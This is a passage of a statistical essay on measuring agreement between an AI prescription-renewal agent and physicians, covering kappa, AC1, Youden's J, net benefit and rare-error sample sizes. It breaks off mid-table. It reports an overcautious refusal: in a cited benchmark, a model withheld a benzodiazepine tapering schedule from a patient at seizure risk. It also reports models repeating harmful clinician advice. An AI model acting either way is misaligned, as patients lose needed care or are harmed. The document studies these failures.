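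In 1993, Ted Byrt, Janet Bishop and John Carlin proposed PABAK, which is 2 × observed agreement − 1. This is kappa with chance agreement fixed at 50%. The adjustment removes the effect of prevalence, but it leaves only the raw agreement rate on a different scale, so PABAK always ranks agents in the same order as percent agreement. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) explains that Byrt and his colleagues also wanted researchers to publish two further indices beside kappa. One is a bias index, (b − c)/n, which is +0.01 for agent A and −0.01 for agent B. The signs show that agent A errs toward approving and agent B toward stopping. The other is a prevalence index, (a − d)/n, which measures how lopsided the sample is and is close to 1 for both agents.

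AC1 is more sophisticated. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argued that raters agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that they guess in only some cases. His derivation goes as follows:

- A rater who guesses tosses a fair coin, so two raters agree half the time when either of them guesses.
- Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly their answers are spread. If p is the average share of cases they approve, the estimate is 4p(1 − p). This is 1 when approvals and refusals are equally common and falls to 0 when all the answers are the same.
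- Chance agreement is half of that, or 2p(1 − p), and it goes into the same formula as kappa.

For agent A and the expert, p is 0.995, so the formula implies that someone guessed in 2% of cases. For agent B and the expert, p is 0.985, which implies guessing in 6% of cases. AC1's estimate of guessing is therefore three times as high for the pair that includes the agent that reads the requests. Gwet's model assumes that every rating is either a coin toss or a correct answer. Agent A's ratings are neither, but they look like certainty under the formula because the agent gives the same answer every time.

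Shankar and Bangdiwala tested these measures on 14 hypothetical tables and recommended the B-statistic, which Bangdiwala had devised. It divides the sum of the squared agreement counts by the sum of the products of the matching row and column totals, (a² + d²) / [(a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d)]. They liked it partly because it stays close to the observed agreement when most cases fall in one cell. That is a problem for a gate, because 990² is so large that the agent's decisions on 10 stop cases barely affect the score.

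### Is a low kappa a defect or a warning?

Gwet's case against kappa is easiest to see with an example. Suppose two raters are each right 95% of the time, on stop cases and harmless cases alike, and make independent errors. They will agree in 90.5% of cases however common stop cases are. But by Gwet's formula, their kappa is 0.81 when half the cases are stop cases and 0.14 when 1% are. Their accuracy is the same in both situations, so it seems unreasonable for their score to drop so much.

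*A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, a study of interviewers diagnosing personality disorders, makes the same complaint with real data. For schizoid personality disorder, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. The study considers the AC1 more believable because raw agreement across the pairs was at least 88%. It also repeats Gwet's objection that kappa's estimate of chance agreement can approach 100%, although coin-tossing would never produce more than 50%. Researchers have found this persuasive, and citations of Gwet's paper grew from 3 in 2010 to 160 in 2021. A letter to a journal criticized one group for still using kappa.

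Vach and Gerke (2023), who counted those citations, argue the opposing case in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They point out that 2p(1 − p) is how often two independent raters with the same approval rate would *disagree*. AC1 therefore rises as the answers become more lopsided, when it ought to fall because lopsided answers make agreement easier. If two raters each approve a random 99% of requests, their AC1 is 0.98.

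In Vach and Gerke's most striking example, two raters each say yes in 90% of cases and never say no to the same case. They agree in 80% of cases, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76. Vach and Gerke also reject Gwet's proof that AC1 is less biased than kappa, because he measured bias against a "true" value defined by his own model of guessing. They call the pressure to switch from kappa to AC1 an attempt at "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules".

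Gwet's own motivating example supports them. Two raters classify 125 people, and both call 118 of them positive. One rater calls 5 of the remaining people negative, and the other calls the last 2 negative. Agreement is 94.4%, yet Scott's pi is −0.03, which Gwet considers counterintuitive. But the raters never called the same person negative. If "negative" meant "stop" and the rater with five negatives were the expert, the other rater, as the agent, would have missed every stop case and raised two false alarms. The agent would still score 0.94 on AC1, Gwet's statistic. A textbook chapter, *Reliability and measurement error*, uses nearly the same table to teach the opposite lesson. Its two radiologists each call 5 of 200 X-rays abnormal, never the same ones, and agree 95% of the time.

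As stop cases become very rare, AC1 approaches percent agreement on all cases and kappa approaches agreement on the stop cases, so choosing between them amounts to choosing which cases to score. AC1 approaches percent agreement because its chance term shrinks to zero. In the two-by-two formula for kappa, a becomes far larger than the other cells, so the numerator, 2(ad − bc), is roughly 2ad and the denominator is roughly a(2d + b + c). Cancelling a leaves 2d / (2d + b + c), which is the agreement on stopping. This is why agent B scores about 0.53 on both kappa and agreement on stopping.

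This makes the two 95% raters look less paradoxical. When only 1% of cases are stop cases, most of each rater's stops are false alarms, so if one rater stops a case, the other would stop it too only about 20% of the time. The raters are as skilled as before, but each decision to stop is much less trustworthy, and a low kappa reflects that.

Kappa's defenders therefore have the stronger argument when agreement is used as a gate. Replacing a near-zero kappa with AC1 hides the warning that an agent may lack discernment. But the critics are right that a low kappa doesn't prove it does. When only 0.1% of cases are stop cases, Agent B's kappa falls to 0.11, yet the agent still catches 80% of them. It would be a mistake to reject an agent for a kappa like that, or to compare kappas from two drug groups with different shares of stop cases.

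de Vet and colleagues add a useful distinction, though it cuts against their title. They say clinicians usually want an absolute measure, the probability that a colleague would make the same diagnosis, whereas kappa is relative to how much the patients vary. A scale that is off by half a kilogram is fine for adults and useless for newborns. However, they accept that a relative measure suits one kind of question, which is whether a test can pick out the abnormal cases in a large population. That is very close to what a regulator needs to know about an AI that renews prescriptions.

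Whoever is right about AC1, the verbal labels commonly used for kappa don't transfer to it. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* applies Landis and Koch's scale to both, so the same data show "moderate" agreement by kappa and "substantial" agreement by AC1. The review *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* presents AC1 as an alternative when a disease is rare, but calls it inappropriate to apply the scale to AC1, as do Vach and Gerke.

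### Sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J

All the measures so far except the bias index give the same result if the agent and the expert swap places. If the expert's decision is the reference standard, it is more direct to score the agent separately on the stop cases and the harmless ones. Sensitivity is the share of stop cases that the agent stops, d / (b + d). Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it lets through, a / (a + c). Agent A has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, while agent B has 80% and 98.8%. Neither number depends on how many stop cases there are, as long as the cases are equally hard.

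In 1950, W. J. Youden combined sensitivity and specificity into an index for diagnostic tests, J = sensitivity + specificity − 1. An agent that ignores the case scores 0, whether it approves everything, refuses everything or tosses a coin, and a perfect agent scores 1. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, contains the same information, since it equals (J + 1)/2. It is 0.50 for agent A and 0.89 for agent B.

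Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend these two measures for choosing AI judges. The authors, most of them at Meta, were interested in judges that estimate how often a language model does something, such as break a safety rule. If the true rate is x, a judge will report

measured rate = sensitivity × x + false-alarm rate × (1 − x)

If two models' true rates differ by 10 percentage points, the rates measured by the judge will differ by 10 × (sensitivity − false-alarm rate), which is 10 × J. The measured difference is 7.9 points if J is 0.79, and zero if J is 0. For this task, J is therefore the fraction of the true difference that appears in the judge's results, and Collot and colleagues derive it rather than merely prefer it.

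They give an example from their own work in which 83 of 1,000 responses broke a rule. One judge caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, and another caught 47 and raised 69. The second judge had higher percent agreement with the correct labels, which they call accuracy, by about 90% to 85%, though it missed 36 violations and the first missed only 20. The first judge had higher balanced accuracy, by 0.81 to 0.75.

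They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges with randomly drawn error rates. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the best at ranking the models in 75% of the choices, compared with 68% for the judge with the highest accuracy. Picking by accuracy led to twice the average loss of picking by balanced accuracy, and its loss more than doubled when violations made up 0.5 to 5% of the labeled examples instead of 30 to 70%. The simulated judges could have any error rates, including ones worse than chance, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to real judges. The larger loss when violations are rare is what we would expect from the arithmetic for agents A and B.

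But J is less suited to a gate than to comparing models, because it implicitly sets how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm. With 10 stop cases and 990 harmless ones, each miss lowers J by 1/10 and each false alarm by 1/990, so a miss counts 99 times as much. An agent C that catches all 10 stop cases but also stops 200 harmless requests has a J of 0.80, slightly above agent B's 0.79, though its kappa is only 0.07. Some people would gladly accept 188 more false alarms to prevent two more misses, and for some drugs they would be right. But the weight of 99 comes entirely from the mix of cases, not from how harmful either error is.

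Collot and colleagues advise checking the full table and the separate error rates, especially where a safety team needs very high sensitivity. They also criticize kappa, arguing that correcting for chance is pointless when the true answers are known. That is reasonable for their labeled test sets, but in a prescribing pilot the "true answers" are one physician's decisions, so sensitivity and specificity are only as reliable as that physician's judgment.

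### When there are almost no cases of one kind

When nearly every case gets the same verdict, percent agreement can be high even if kappa is below zero. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) used deliberately difficult prompts to make a small language model fail, and had three AI judges decide whether each response was a failure. The judges voted "fail" 90 to 97% of the time. Each pair agreed on 80 to 87% of responses, but their kappas were between −0.05 and −0.11.

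Khandelwal attributes the low kappas to prevalence and suggests reporting disagreement by type of task instead. This breakdown is informative because the judges were unanimous on every reasoning task but split on a third of the instruction-following ones. Still, prevalence doesn't fully explain the low kappas. The published percentages fit 30 responses (the size of the pilot), not the 45 that the paper gives. If there were 30, no two judges ever passed the same response, so they agreed only on fails.

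This doesn't show that the judges were bad, either. If two judges each passed 3 of 30 responses at random, they would have no passes in common 72% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of anything. Khandelwal also concluded that every prompt had produced a genuine failure. If so, the sample contained no good responses, so one half of Youden's J can't be calculated, and no other formula could measure how well the judges recognize good responses.

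A researcher can sometimes fix this by changing the sample. The benchmark RewardBench pairs a good answer with a worse one, and it originally listed the good answer first in every pair. When the right answer is always the same, kappa is zero no matter how good the judge is, and Norman and colleagues had predicted values of at most 0.05. They then put each pair in random order, so the right answer came first about half the time, and their 21 judges had kappas from 0.62 to 0.90.

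A developer can add more stop cases, where the agent should not act alone, to the test. If A and B kept the same error rates on a test of 100 stop cases and 100 harmless ones, they would agree with the expert 50% and 89% of the time, so percent agreement would rank them correctly. The added cases have to be as hard to spot as real ones. An agent might catch an invented patient who reports heavy bleeding in the first sentence but miss a real one who mentions a few bruises.

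### Which numbers belong together

Four counts are enough to calculate every measure in this section: total cases (1,000 for agent B), stop cases (10), misses (2) and false alarms (12). A regulator could require all four and make percent agreement optional. The raw counts matter because "80% sensitivity" could mean that an agent caught 8 of 10 stop cases or 800 of 1,000, and an estimate based on only 10 cases is very uncertain.

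If the report has to use rates, it needs at least sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. An agent that stops every request would have perfect sensitivity, so specificity is needed too. How often a stop is justified also depends on prevalence. When prevalence is 1%, 8 of Agent B's 20 stops are correct, but at 0.1%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 1 in 16 would be. Physicians who receive 15 needless referrals for each real one may stop reading them carefully.

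Utah's published percentages allow part of this calculation. Assuming the physicians were correct, the Doctronic AI had a sensitivity of 75%, a specificity of 88% and a J of 0.63. Agreement was 90% on renewing and 72% on not renewing. These figures combine all the drugs and every reason for not renewing, so we can't tell from them whether the AI caught the few dangerous requests or only the many that lacked a laboratory result. To show this, Utah would need to publish the counts for each medication group and risk level, and describe every miss.

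A developer who adds stop cases to the test also has to report that. Sensitivity and specificity from such a test can still apply in ordinary practice if the added cases are realistic. Percent agreement, kappa and agreement on stopping depend on the share of stop cases, so they have to be recalculated for the share the agent will actually meet.

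## When some errors cost far more than others

Ranking agents by percent agreement gives the same order as ranking them by total cost, provided that a miss and a false alarm cost the same. Let a false alarm cost 1 unit, which might be the few minutes a physician spends on a request that needed no attention, and let a miss cost R units. An agent's errors over a set of cases then cost

total cost = R × misses + false alarms

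If R is 1, the total is the number of disagreements, so the agent with the lowest total has the highest percent agreement. Anyone who compares agents by percent agreement is therefore treating R as 1, usually without meaning to.

### The break-even ratio

Agent A, which approves everything, missed 10 stop cases in 1,000 requests. Agent B missed 2 and raised 12 false alarms. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does R, Agent A's errors do 10R units of harm and Agent B's do 2R + 12. These totals are equal when R = 1.5, so Agent B is better if a miss is more than one and a half times as harmful as a false alarm, which must be true of nearly every drug.

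The next table adds agent C, which missed nothing but raised 200 false alarms. It also adds the option of keeping prior review, in which a physician who makes no mistakes checks all 1,000 requests, 990 of them needlessly.

| Total cost if a miss costs as much as... | 1 false alarm | 10 false alarms | 500 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Agent B | 14 | 32 | 1,012 |
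| Agent C | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Physician reviews everything | 990 | 990 | 990 |

Agent B is clearly the best option if a missed stop case is 10 times as bad as a needless review, but slightly worse than keeping the physician if it is 500 times as bad. Agent B spares the physician 978 needless reviews and misses 2 stop cases, so it saves 489 reviews per miss. Letting it act alone is better than keeping the physician only if a miss is less than 489 times as bad as a needless review. Agent C overtakes agent B at a much lower ratio, 94.

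We can do the same calculation for a real agent. Utah's physicians agreed with 91% of the Doctronic AI's recommendations to renew. Acting alone, the AI would have saved about 10 needless reviews (91/9) for each renewal the physicians would have held back, or about 32 if a second physician's approval also counts as agreement. That is a good trade if the typical miss is a slightly overdue blood test, but a terrible one if it is a patient with internal bleeding. We can calculate the number of reviews saved per miss from the agreement rate, but someone still has to decide how many saved reviews would justify a miss.

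False alarms can also do harm. A handover takes a few minutes if a physician answers the same day, but a patient who waits two weeks for an anticoagulant may have a stroke in the meantime. R therefore depends both on the drug and on how quickly people deal with the cases they receive.

### Weighted kappa

Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, extended his coefficient so that some disagreements could count more than others. The analyst assigns a penalty to each combination of answers, adds up the penalties, and compares the total with the one expected by chance:

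weighted kappa = 1 − (observed penalties / penalties expected by chance)

Suppose the agent and the expert can each renew a prescription, hold it for a test, or send the patient to a physician the same day. *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters* describes the two usual schemes for weighting disagreements. Linear weights use the number of steps between the two answers, and quadratic weights use the square of that number. The table gives the linear penalties, with the quadratic ones in parentheses.

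| | Expert: renew | Expert: hold for a test | Expert: same-day physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent: renew** | 0 | 1 (1) | 2 (4) |
| **Agent: hold for a test** | 1 (1) | 0 | 1 (1) |
| **Agent: same-day physician** | 2 (4) | 1 (1) | 0 |

In the top right cell, a patient who may be bleeding gets more of the drug, while in the bottom left cell, a healthy patient gets an unnecessary appointment. Both schemes penalize these errors equally because they count the distance between two answers but not the direction of the error. If the only answers are "proceed" and "stop", every disagreement has the same distance, and both schemes give ordinary kappa.

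Researchers can overlook this symmetry even when they consider one kind of error worse than the other. *Community Health Workers Equipped with an mHealth Application Can Accurately Diagnose Hypertension* compared health workers' assessments in rural Guatemala with a physician's. The researchers worried more about missed hypertension, since it can lead to heart attacks and strokes, and chose their weights to reflect this. But the weights gave workers zero credit both for clearing a patient the physician had diagnosed with hypertension and for diagnosing it in a patient the physician had cleared.

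In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), two language models and a clinician graded 20 medical facts as critical, supporting or peripheral. They disagreed on six, always by one grade, and linear-weighted kappa was 0.63. In four of the six, the models called a fact critical and the clinician called it supporting. Weighted kappa would have been the same if the models had instead downgraded four facts that the clinician considered critical, which would have been much more dangerous.

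The formula allows asymmetric weights. *Disease identification based on ambulatory drugs dispensation and in-hospital ICD-10 diagnoses*, for example, uses a version for two-by-two tables in which the weight sets the importance of false negatives relative to false positives. But the analyst first has to decide whose answer is the reference standard and then justify a separate weight for every kind of error, and three possible answers produce six kinds.

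Asymmetric weights improve the ranking of our agents. If a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, weighted kappa is 0 for agent A, 0.73 for B and 0.30 for C. If a miss is as bad as 500 false alarms, the values are 0, 0.79 and 0.95. But a rule that stops every request, which amounts to keeping prior review, also has a weighted kappa of 0, because it makes the same decision in every case. At a ratio of 500, weighted kappa would therefore rank agent B far above prior review, even though B's errors do more harm than prior review's. Weighted kappa still measures agreement relative to chance rather than the harm an agent does.

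Weighted kappa also depends on how often each rater uses each category. In *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, three models matched the experts' classification in 51 to 52% of cases, but their linear-weighted kappas were 0.19, 0.15 and 0.08. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first initially, but Gemini 3 Pro ranked above it when the researchers grouped the scores into categories differently.

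### Net benefit

Medical statisticians have a more direct measure. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, started from the threshold probability, the risk of disease at which a patient would just choose treatment. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. This doctor's threshold is 10%. The odds at 10% are 1 to 9, so the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The formula uses these odds as an exchange rate:

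net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

where p is the threshold probability and n is the number of patients. For a renewal agent, a true positive is a stop case that it stops, and a false positive is a false alarm. If a miss costs as much as 10 false alarms, p is 1/11 and the odds are 1 to 10. Agent B's net benefit is then

8/1,000 − 12/1,000 × 1/10 = 0.0068

This is as good as catching 6.8 stop cases per 1,000 requests with no false alarms. Agent A scores 0, and agent C scores −0.010, so at this exchange rate C is worse than approving everything.

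Net benefit always ranks agents in the same order as total cost, but it also provides two useful comparisons, which Vickers and colleagues call "intervention for all" and "intervention for none". For an agreement gate, these correspond to a physician reviewing every request and to nobody reviewing any.

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, so nobody has to choose a single threshold. Agent B has a higher net benefit than either approving everything or reviewing everything at any threshold between 0.2% and 40%. A regulator only has to decide whether a reasonable threshold for the drug lies in that range. Each drug group would need its own curve, though, because a single threshold treats every miss as equally bad.

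### When the average itself misleads

Expected cost treats one error that costs 1,000 units as equal to 1,000 errors that cost 1 unit each. This is reasonable for needless phone calls, which add up to a predictable workload, but less reasonable for deaths. A developer who finds too many false alarms in an audit can fix the agent next month, but a death can't be reversed, and the patient who dies doesn't benefit from the time the agent saved other people.

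The average loss is also hard to estimate when losses can be extreme. Suppose 1 decision in 10,000 kills someone, and an analyst counts a death as equal to a million false alarms. The expected loss from deaths is then equal to 100 false alarms per decision. Yet about 90% of samples of 1,000 decisions would contain no death, and in those samples the agent would appear to do little harm. If another analyst counts a death as equal to 10 million false alarms, the expected loss is 10 times higher. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the frequency of an error that may not appear in the sample and on a disputed judgment of how bad that error is.

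An AI agent's errors can also be correlated. A physician who doesn't know about a drug interaction endangers only their own patients, but an agent with the same gap in its knowledge repeats the error for every patient who takes both drugs.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about agents outside medicine. They left safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. They point out that aviation regulators set a separate target for catastrophic failures, one per billion flight hours. They tested 15 models on general-assistant and customer-service tasks and used a language model to grade each rule violation as low, medium or high severity. In the customer-service tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common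 violation, and high-severity violations were rare among the newest models.

Rabanser and colleagues' separate safety score still has a version of the problem it was supposed to avoid. It weights low-, medium- and high-severity violations at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so exposing a customer's private data would count as much as four low-severity violations. An agent with a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent with a low-severity violation in 4%. Their advice to treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint is better than the score.

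In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), a judge reads the log of an agent's actions and grades only the single worst outcome, from 0 to 6, instead of averaging within a task. In one example, a user asks for a lunch event with Sarah. The agent creates it, but also creates a second event, "Important message!", and invites an outsider. The judge gives this a 4, regardless of how well the agent handled the lunch.

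### Studies that grade AI errors by harm

The most thorough medical example is *First, do NOHARM* (2025, revised 2026). Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues took 100 cases based on real questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists, and listed 4,249 actions a physician might take in response. Three physicians rated each action on a 9-point scale that combined how appropriate it was with how much harm an error would cause. A model could err by recommending something harmful (commission) or by leaving out something the patient needed (omission).

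The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 language models and 4 specialized clinical tools. Doing nothing would have been potentially severe in 37% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. The most dangerous error for an agent that renews prescriptions is also likely to be an omission, such as failing to ask about bleeding, and a renewal with that omission looks just like a correct one in the record.

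These rates do not estimate how many patients would be hurt. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automated grader was very strict about omissions, that many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, and that harm would occur only if someone followed the advice as if it were complete.

An overly cautious model can also make errors of omission. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) contains 60 scenarios in which a model's safety training conflicts with good care. In one, a patient has taken a high dose of alprazolam for three years, has 10 days of pills left, and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus refused to give the patient a tapering schedule, but provided one when a psychiatrist appeared to be asking. A benchmark that scored only harmful advice would have missed this error.

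But scoring omission harm separately doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will notice it. An AI judge found no omission harm in 477 of 551 responses in which a more structured evaluation had found some. Physicians who used the judge's rubric agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with each other, so Gringras blames the rubric, which limits the penalty for a refusal that directs the patient to usable help.

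Other studies report results separately by level of harm or direction of error. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave models a clinician's notes that contained bad recommendations and counted how many the models repeated. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, repeated 59% of those that could cause mild harm and 26% of those that could cause death. GPT-4o repeated 90% and 78%. A single rate would have hidden how poorly GPT-4o filtered out the potentially lethal ones. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared an AI judge with clinicians on 1,350 pairs of ratings. The judge underestimated serious risk in 4.5% of them and overestimated it in 3.9%, two errors that an agreement rate would have combined.

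### What Utah's risk grades can show

Doctronic graded the risk of its disagreements with physicians, and the grades ran from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of AI Policy. These grades are more informative than the agreement rate alone, because they suggest that the typical miss was closer to an overdue blood test than to internal bleeding. One miss for every 10 reviews saved might therefore be acceptable in the typical case.

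The grades must be estimates of potential harm, because a physician authorized every prescription in that phase. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) distinguishes scales that grade what happened to a patient, such as the World Health Organization's, from scales like Dean and Barber's, which are used when the outcome is unknown and grade the harm a medication error could have caused. A grader using the second kind has to imagine how the case would have gone, and Doctronic had an interest in the result.

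The office's update also doesn't give the number of cases at each grade or separate misses from false alarms. If most of the "no risk" cases were needless escalations, we can't use them to judge the risk of the renewals that physicians rejected. And because only disagreements were graded, the grades leave out any dangerous renewal that the AI and the physician both approved.

### How well raters agree on severity

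Two clinicians in the study by Lopez and colleagues independently graded 114 recommendations on a five-level scale from no harm to death. They chose the same level for 78% of them. Kappa was 0.72 without weights, 0.81 with linear weights and 0.88 with quadratic weights, so the same ratings count as "substantial" or "almost perfect" agreement depending on the weighting.

Wu and colleagues report 95.5% concordance, counting ratings as concordant if they differ by no more than two points. On their scale, 7, 8 and 9 mean that leaving out an action would cause mild, moderate and severe harm. Three physicians who gave those three ratings would count as concordant, even though they agreed only that the patient needed the action.

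Other results are worse:

- Two physicians who scored omission harm for Gringras had a weighted kappa of 0.58.
- In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), two AI judges had a kappa of 0.86 on whether an answer was accurate but only 0.37 on how severe the harm was.
- General practitioners in *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England* agreed in 92.9% of 3,447 cases on whether avoidable harm had occurred, with a kappa of just 0.12. Those figures imply that they would have agreed about 92% of the time by chance.
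- When nurses in *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* graded a mislabeled specimen, 110 called it moderate harm and 103 called it a "sentinel event", a label for the gravest incidents.

The rule for resolving disagreements between raters therefore matters. Lopez and colleagues used the more severe of two ratings. Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three physicians did, and otherwise moved it down a level. Both rules are defensible, but the second yields fewer severe errors from the same ratings, so the first is safer for deciding whether an agent may act alone.

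### The objection that severity weights are subjective

No experiment can determine whether a stroke is as bad as 500 needless phone calls or 5,000, and a developer could pick whichever number makes its agent look good. Raw agreement also assumes a ratio, because it weights both errors equally, and hardly anyone would defend a ratio of 1 for decisions about a blood thinner.

Often the exact ratio doesn't matter. Someone who thinks a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm and someone who thinks it is 400 times as bad will both prefer agent B to agent A. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* treats exchange rates as subjective and therefore recommends plotting the result over a reasonable range of them. *Beyond accuracy* gives the example of a test that produces false positives in 4% of people and false negatives in 1%. False positives are the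 bigger problem if the two are equally harmful, but false negatives are the bigger problem if each is five times as harmful as a false positive. The answer changes at a ratio of 4, so people only need to agree on whether the ratio is above or below 4.

The objection is serious when the plausible range of ratios includes the break-even point. For example, Utah's break-even point is about 10 reviews per miss, and reasonable physicians could disagree about whether an average miss is worse than 10 reviews. The choice of ratio then decides whether the agent passes, so someone other than the developer should set it before the results are in.

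Weights from research benchmarks are a poor substitute. Wu and colleagues weight mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24. They chose these numbers because small changes to them barely affected the ranking of the models, which is sensible for a leaderboard but doesn't mean that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five AI models grade medical answers on seven kinds of harm, including privacy and economic harm but not physical injury. They describe their weights as an expert-designed synthesis and recommend that clinicians and ethicists validate them through a formal consensus process before anyone uses them in practice.

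## How many reviewed cases it takes to see a rare error

No matter how much weight a regulator gives severe errors, reviewers can count only those that occur in the cases they review. Suppose an agent makes a severe error in one of every 1,000 renewals. The chance that the first 250 contain none is 0.999^250, or 78%, so physicians who checked all 250 perfectly would probably find no severe errors.

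### The rule of three

After a clean review, we can ask how high the severe-error rate (severe errors divided by all the cases the agent decides) could still be. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no severe error in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

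(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch and colleagues, 1995) recommended it for samples of more than 30 and urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero.

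By this rule, finding no severe errors in 250 reviews, the size of Utah's first phase, is compatible with a severe error rate of up to 1.2%. Finding none in 1,000 reviews is compatible with a rate of up to 0.3%. If the agent then decides 20,000 cases alone, it would make 240 severe errors at a rate of 1.2% and 60 at 0.3%.

The 240 is an upper limit rather than a forecast, and the agent might make no severe errors at all. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who put such limits into later calculations, in an effort to be conservative, can end up with worse decisions. It helps to look at several possible rates:

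| True severe-error rate | Chance that 250 cases contain none | Chance that 1,000 cases contain none | Expected number in 20,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | less than 0.01% | 200 |
| 1 in 500 | 61% | 14% | 40 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 37% | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 90% | 2 |

Finding no severe errors in 250 reviewed cases is good evidence that the agent isn't the one that makes a severe error in one case out of a hundred, but it hardly helps distinguish between the other three agents.

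Analysts can also report different upper limits from the same data. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that a standard 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so with zero events it gives 97.5% confidence. Its upper limit is then about 3.7/n, or 1.5% after 250 cases. If the reviewers find severe errors, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.7 after one error and 6.3 after two.

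*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also points out that combining several upper limits compounds their pessimism. If ten medication groups each have 250 clean reviews, the limit is 1.2% for each group but only 0.12% for all 2,500 cases together. The pooled limit is fine for estimating total errors if each group's share of cases stays the same. But the limit for anticoagulants alone is still 1.2%, because 2,250 clean renewals of other drugs are little evidence of whether the agent notices bleeding.

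### Only stop cases test the miss rate

An agent can have a low severe-error rate simply because dangerous requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, an agent that approves everything (agent A) has a severe-error rate of 0.1% and a 78% chance of making no severe errors in 250 reviewed cases. To tell whether an agent can recognize dangerous requests, we need its miss rate, and only the stop cases provide evidence about that.

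Agent B caught 8 of the 10 stop cases among 1,000 requests. The standard exact 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 44% to 97%. The lower end is the sensitivity at which an agent would catch 8 or more of 10 only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the sensitivity at which it would catch 8 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Agent B's miss rate could therefore be 3% or 56%, and the 990 harmless requests don't narrow that range. If it had caught 800 of 1,000 stop cases, the interval would be 77% to 82%.

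The formula behind the rule of three also gives the number of stop cases an agent must catch in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that its miss rate is below a chosen limit. For a limit of 5%, that number is 59, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05.

| To show a miss rate below | Stop cases needed, with no misses | Random cases needed at 1% prevalence | Random cases needed at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
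| 20% | 14 | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| 10% | 29 | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 5,900 | 59,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 29,900 | 299,000 |

These are minimum sizes, and good agents will often fail such a small test. An agent that misses only 1% of stop cases has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 59 and failing. A test with 124 stop cases that allows two misses is just as strict about the 5% limit, and this agent would pass it 87% of the time.

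Physicians in the Doctronic pilot held back in about a quarter of cases, so a sample of 250 would include about 65 such cases. Those are enough to test the AI on stop cases in general, most of which needed more information. But if only one in 20 of the 65 were dangerous, the sample would contain about three dangerous requests, and an agent that caught all three could still miss more than half of dangerous requests over the long run.

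The record of each case has to show which kind of error occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a monitor that decides whether to interrupt a self-driving car's planned maneuver. In their illustrative log, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two misses. Its error rate is 0.008%, but if only 20 decisions called for an intervention, it missed 10% of those. They show that when a log doesn't record the type of each failure, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

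### Choosing which cases to review

Reviewers can use an enriched sample, which includes more likely stop cases than they would see by taking cases as they come. One way is to stratify, which means sorting the cases into groups and sampling each group at its own rate.

Suppose a simple rule flags any request where the patient mentions bleeding, a new drug or a recent hospital stay. It flags 1,000 of 20,000 requests, and physicians review 500 flagged and 500 unflagged requests.

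| | Flagged | Not flagged |
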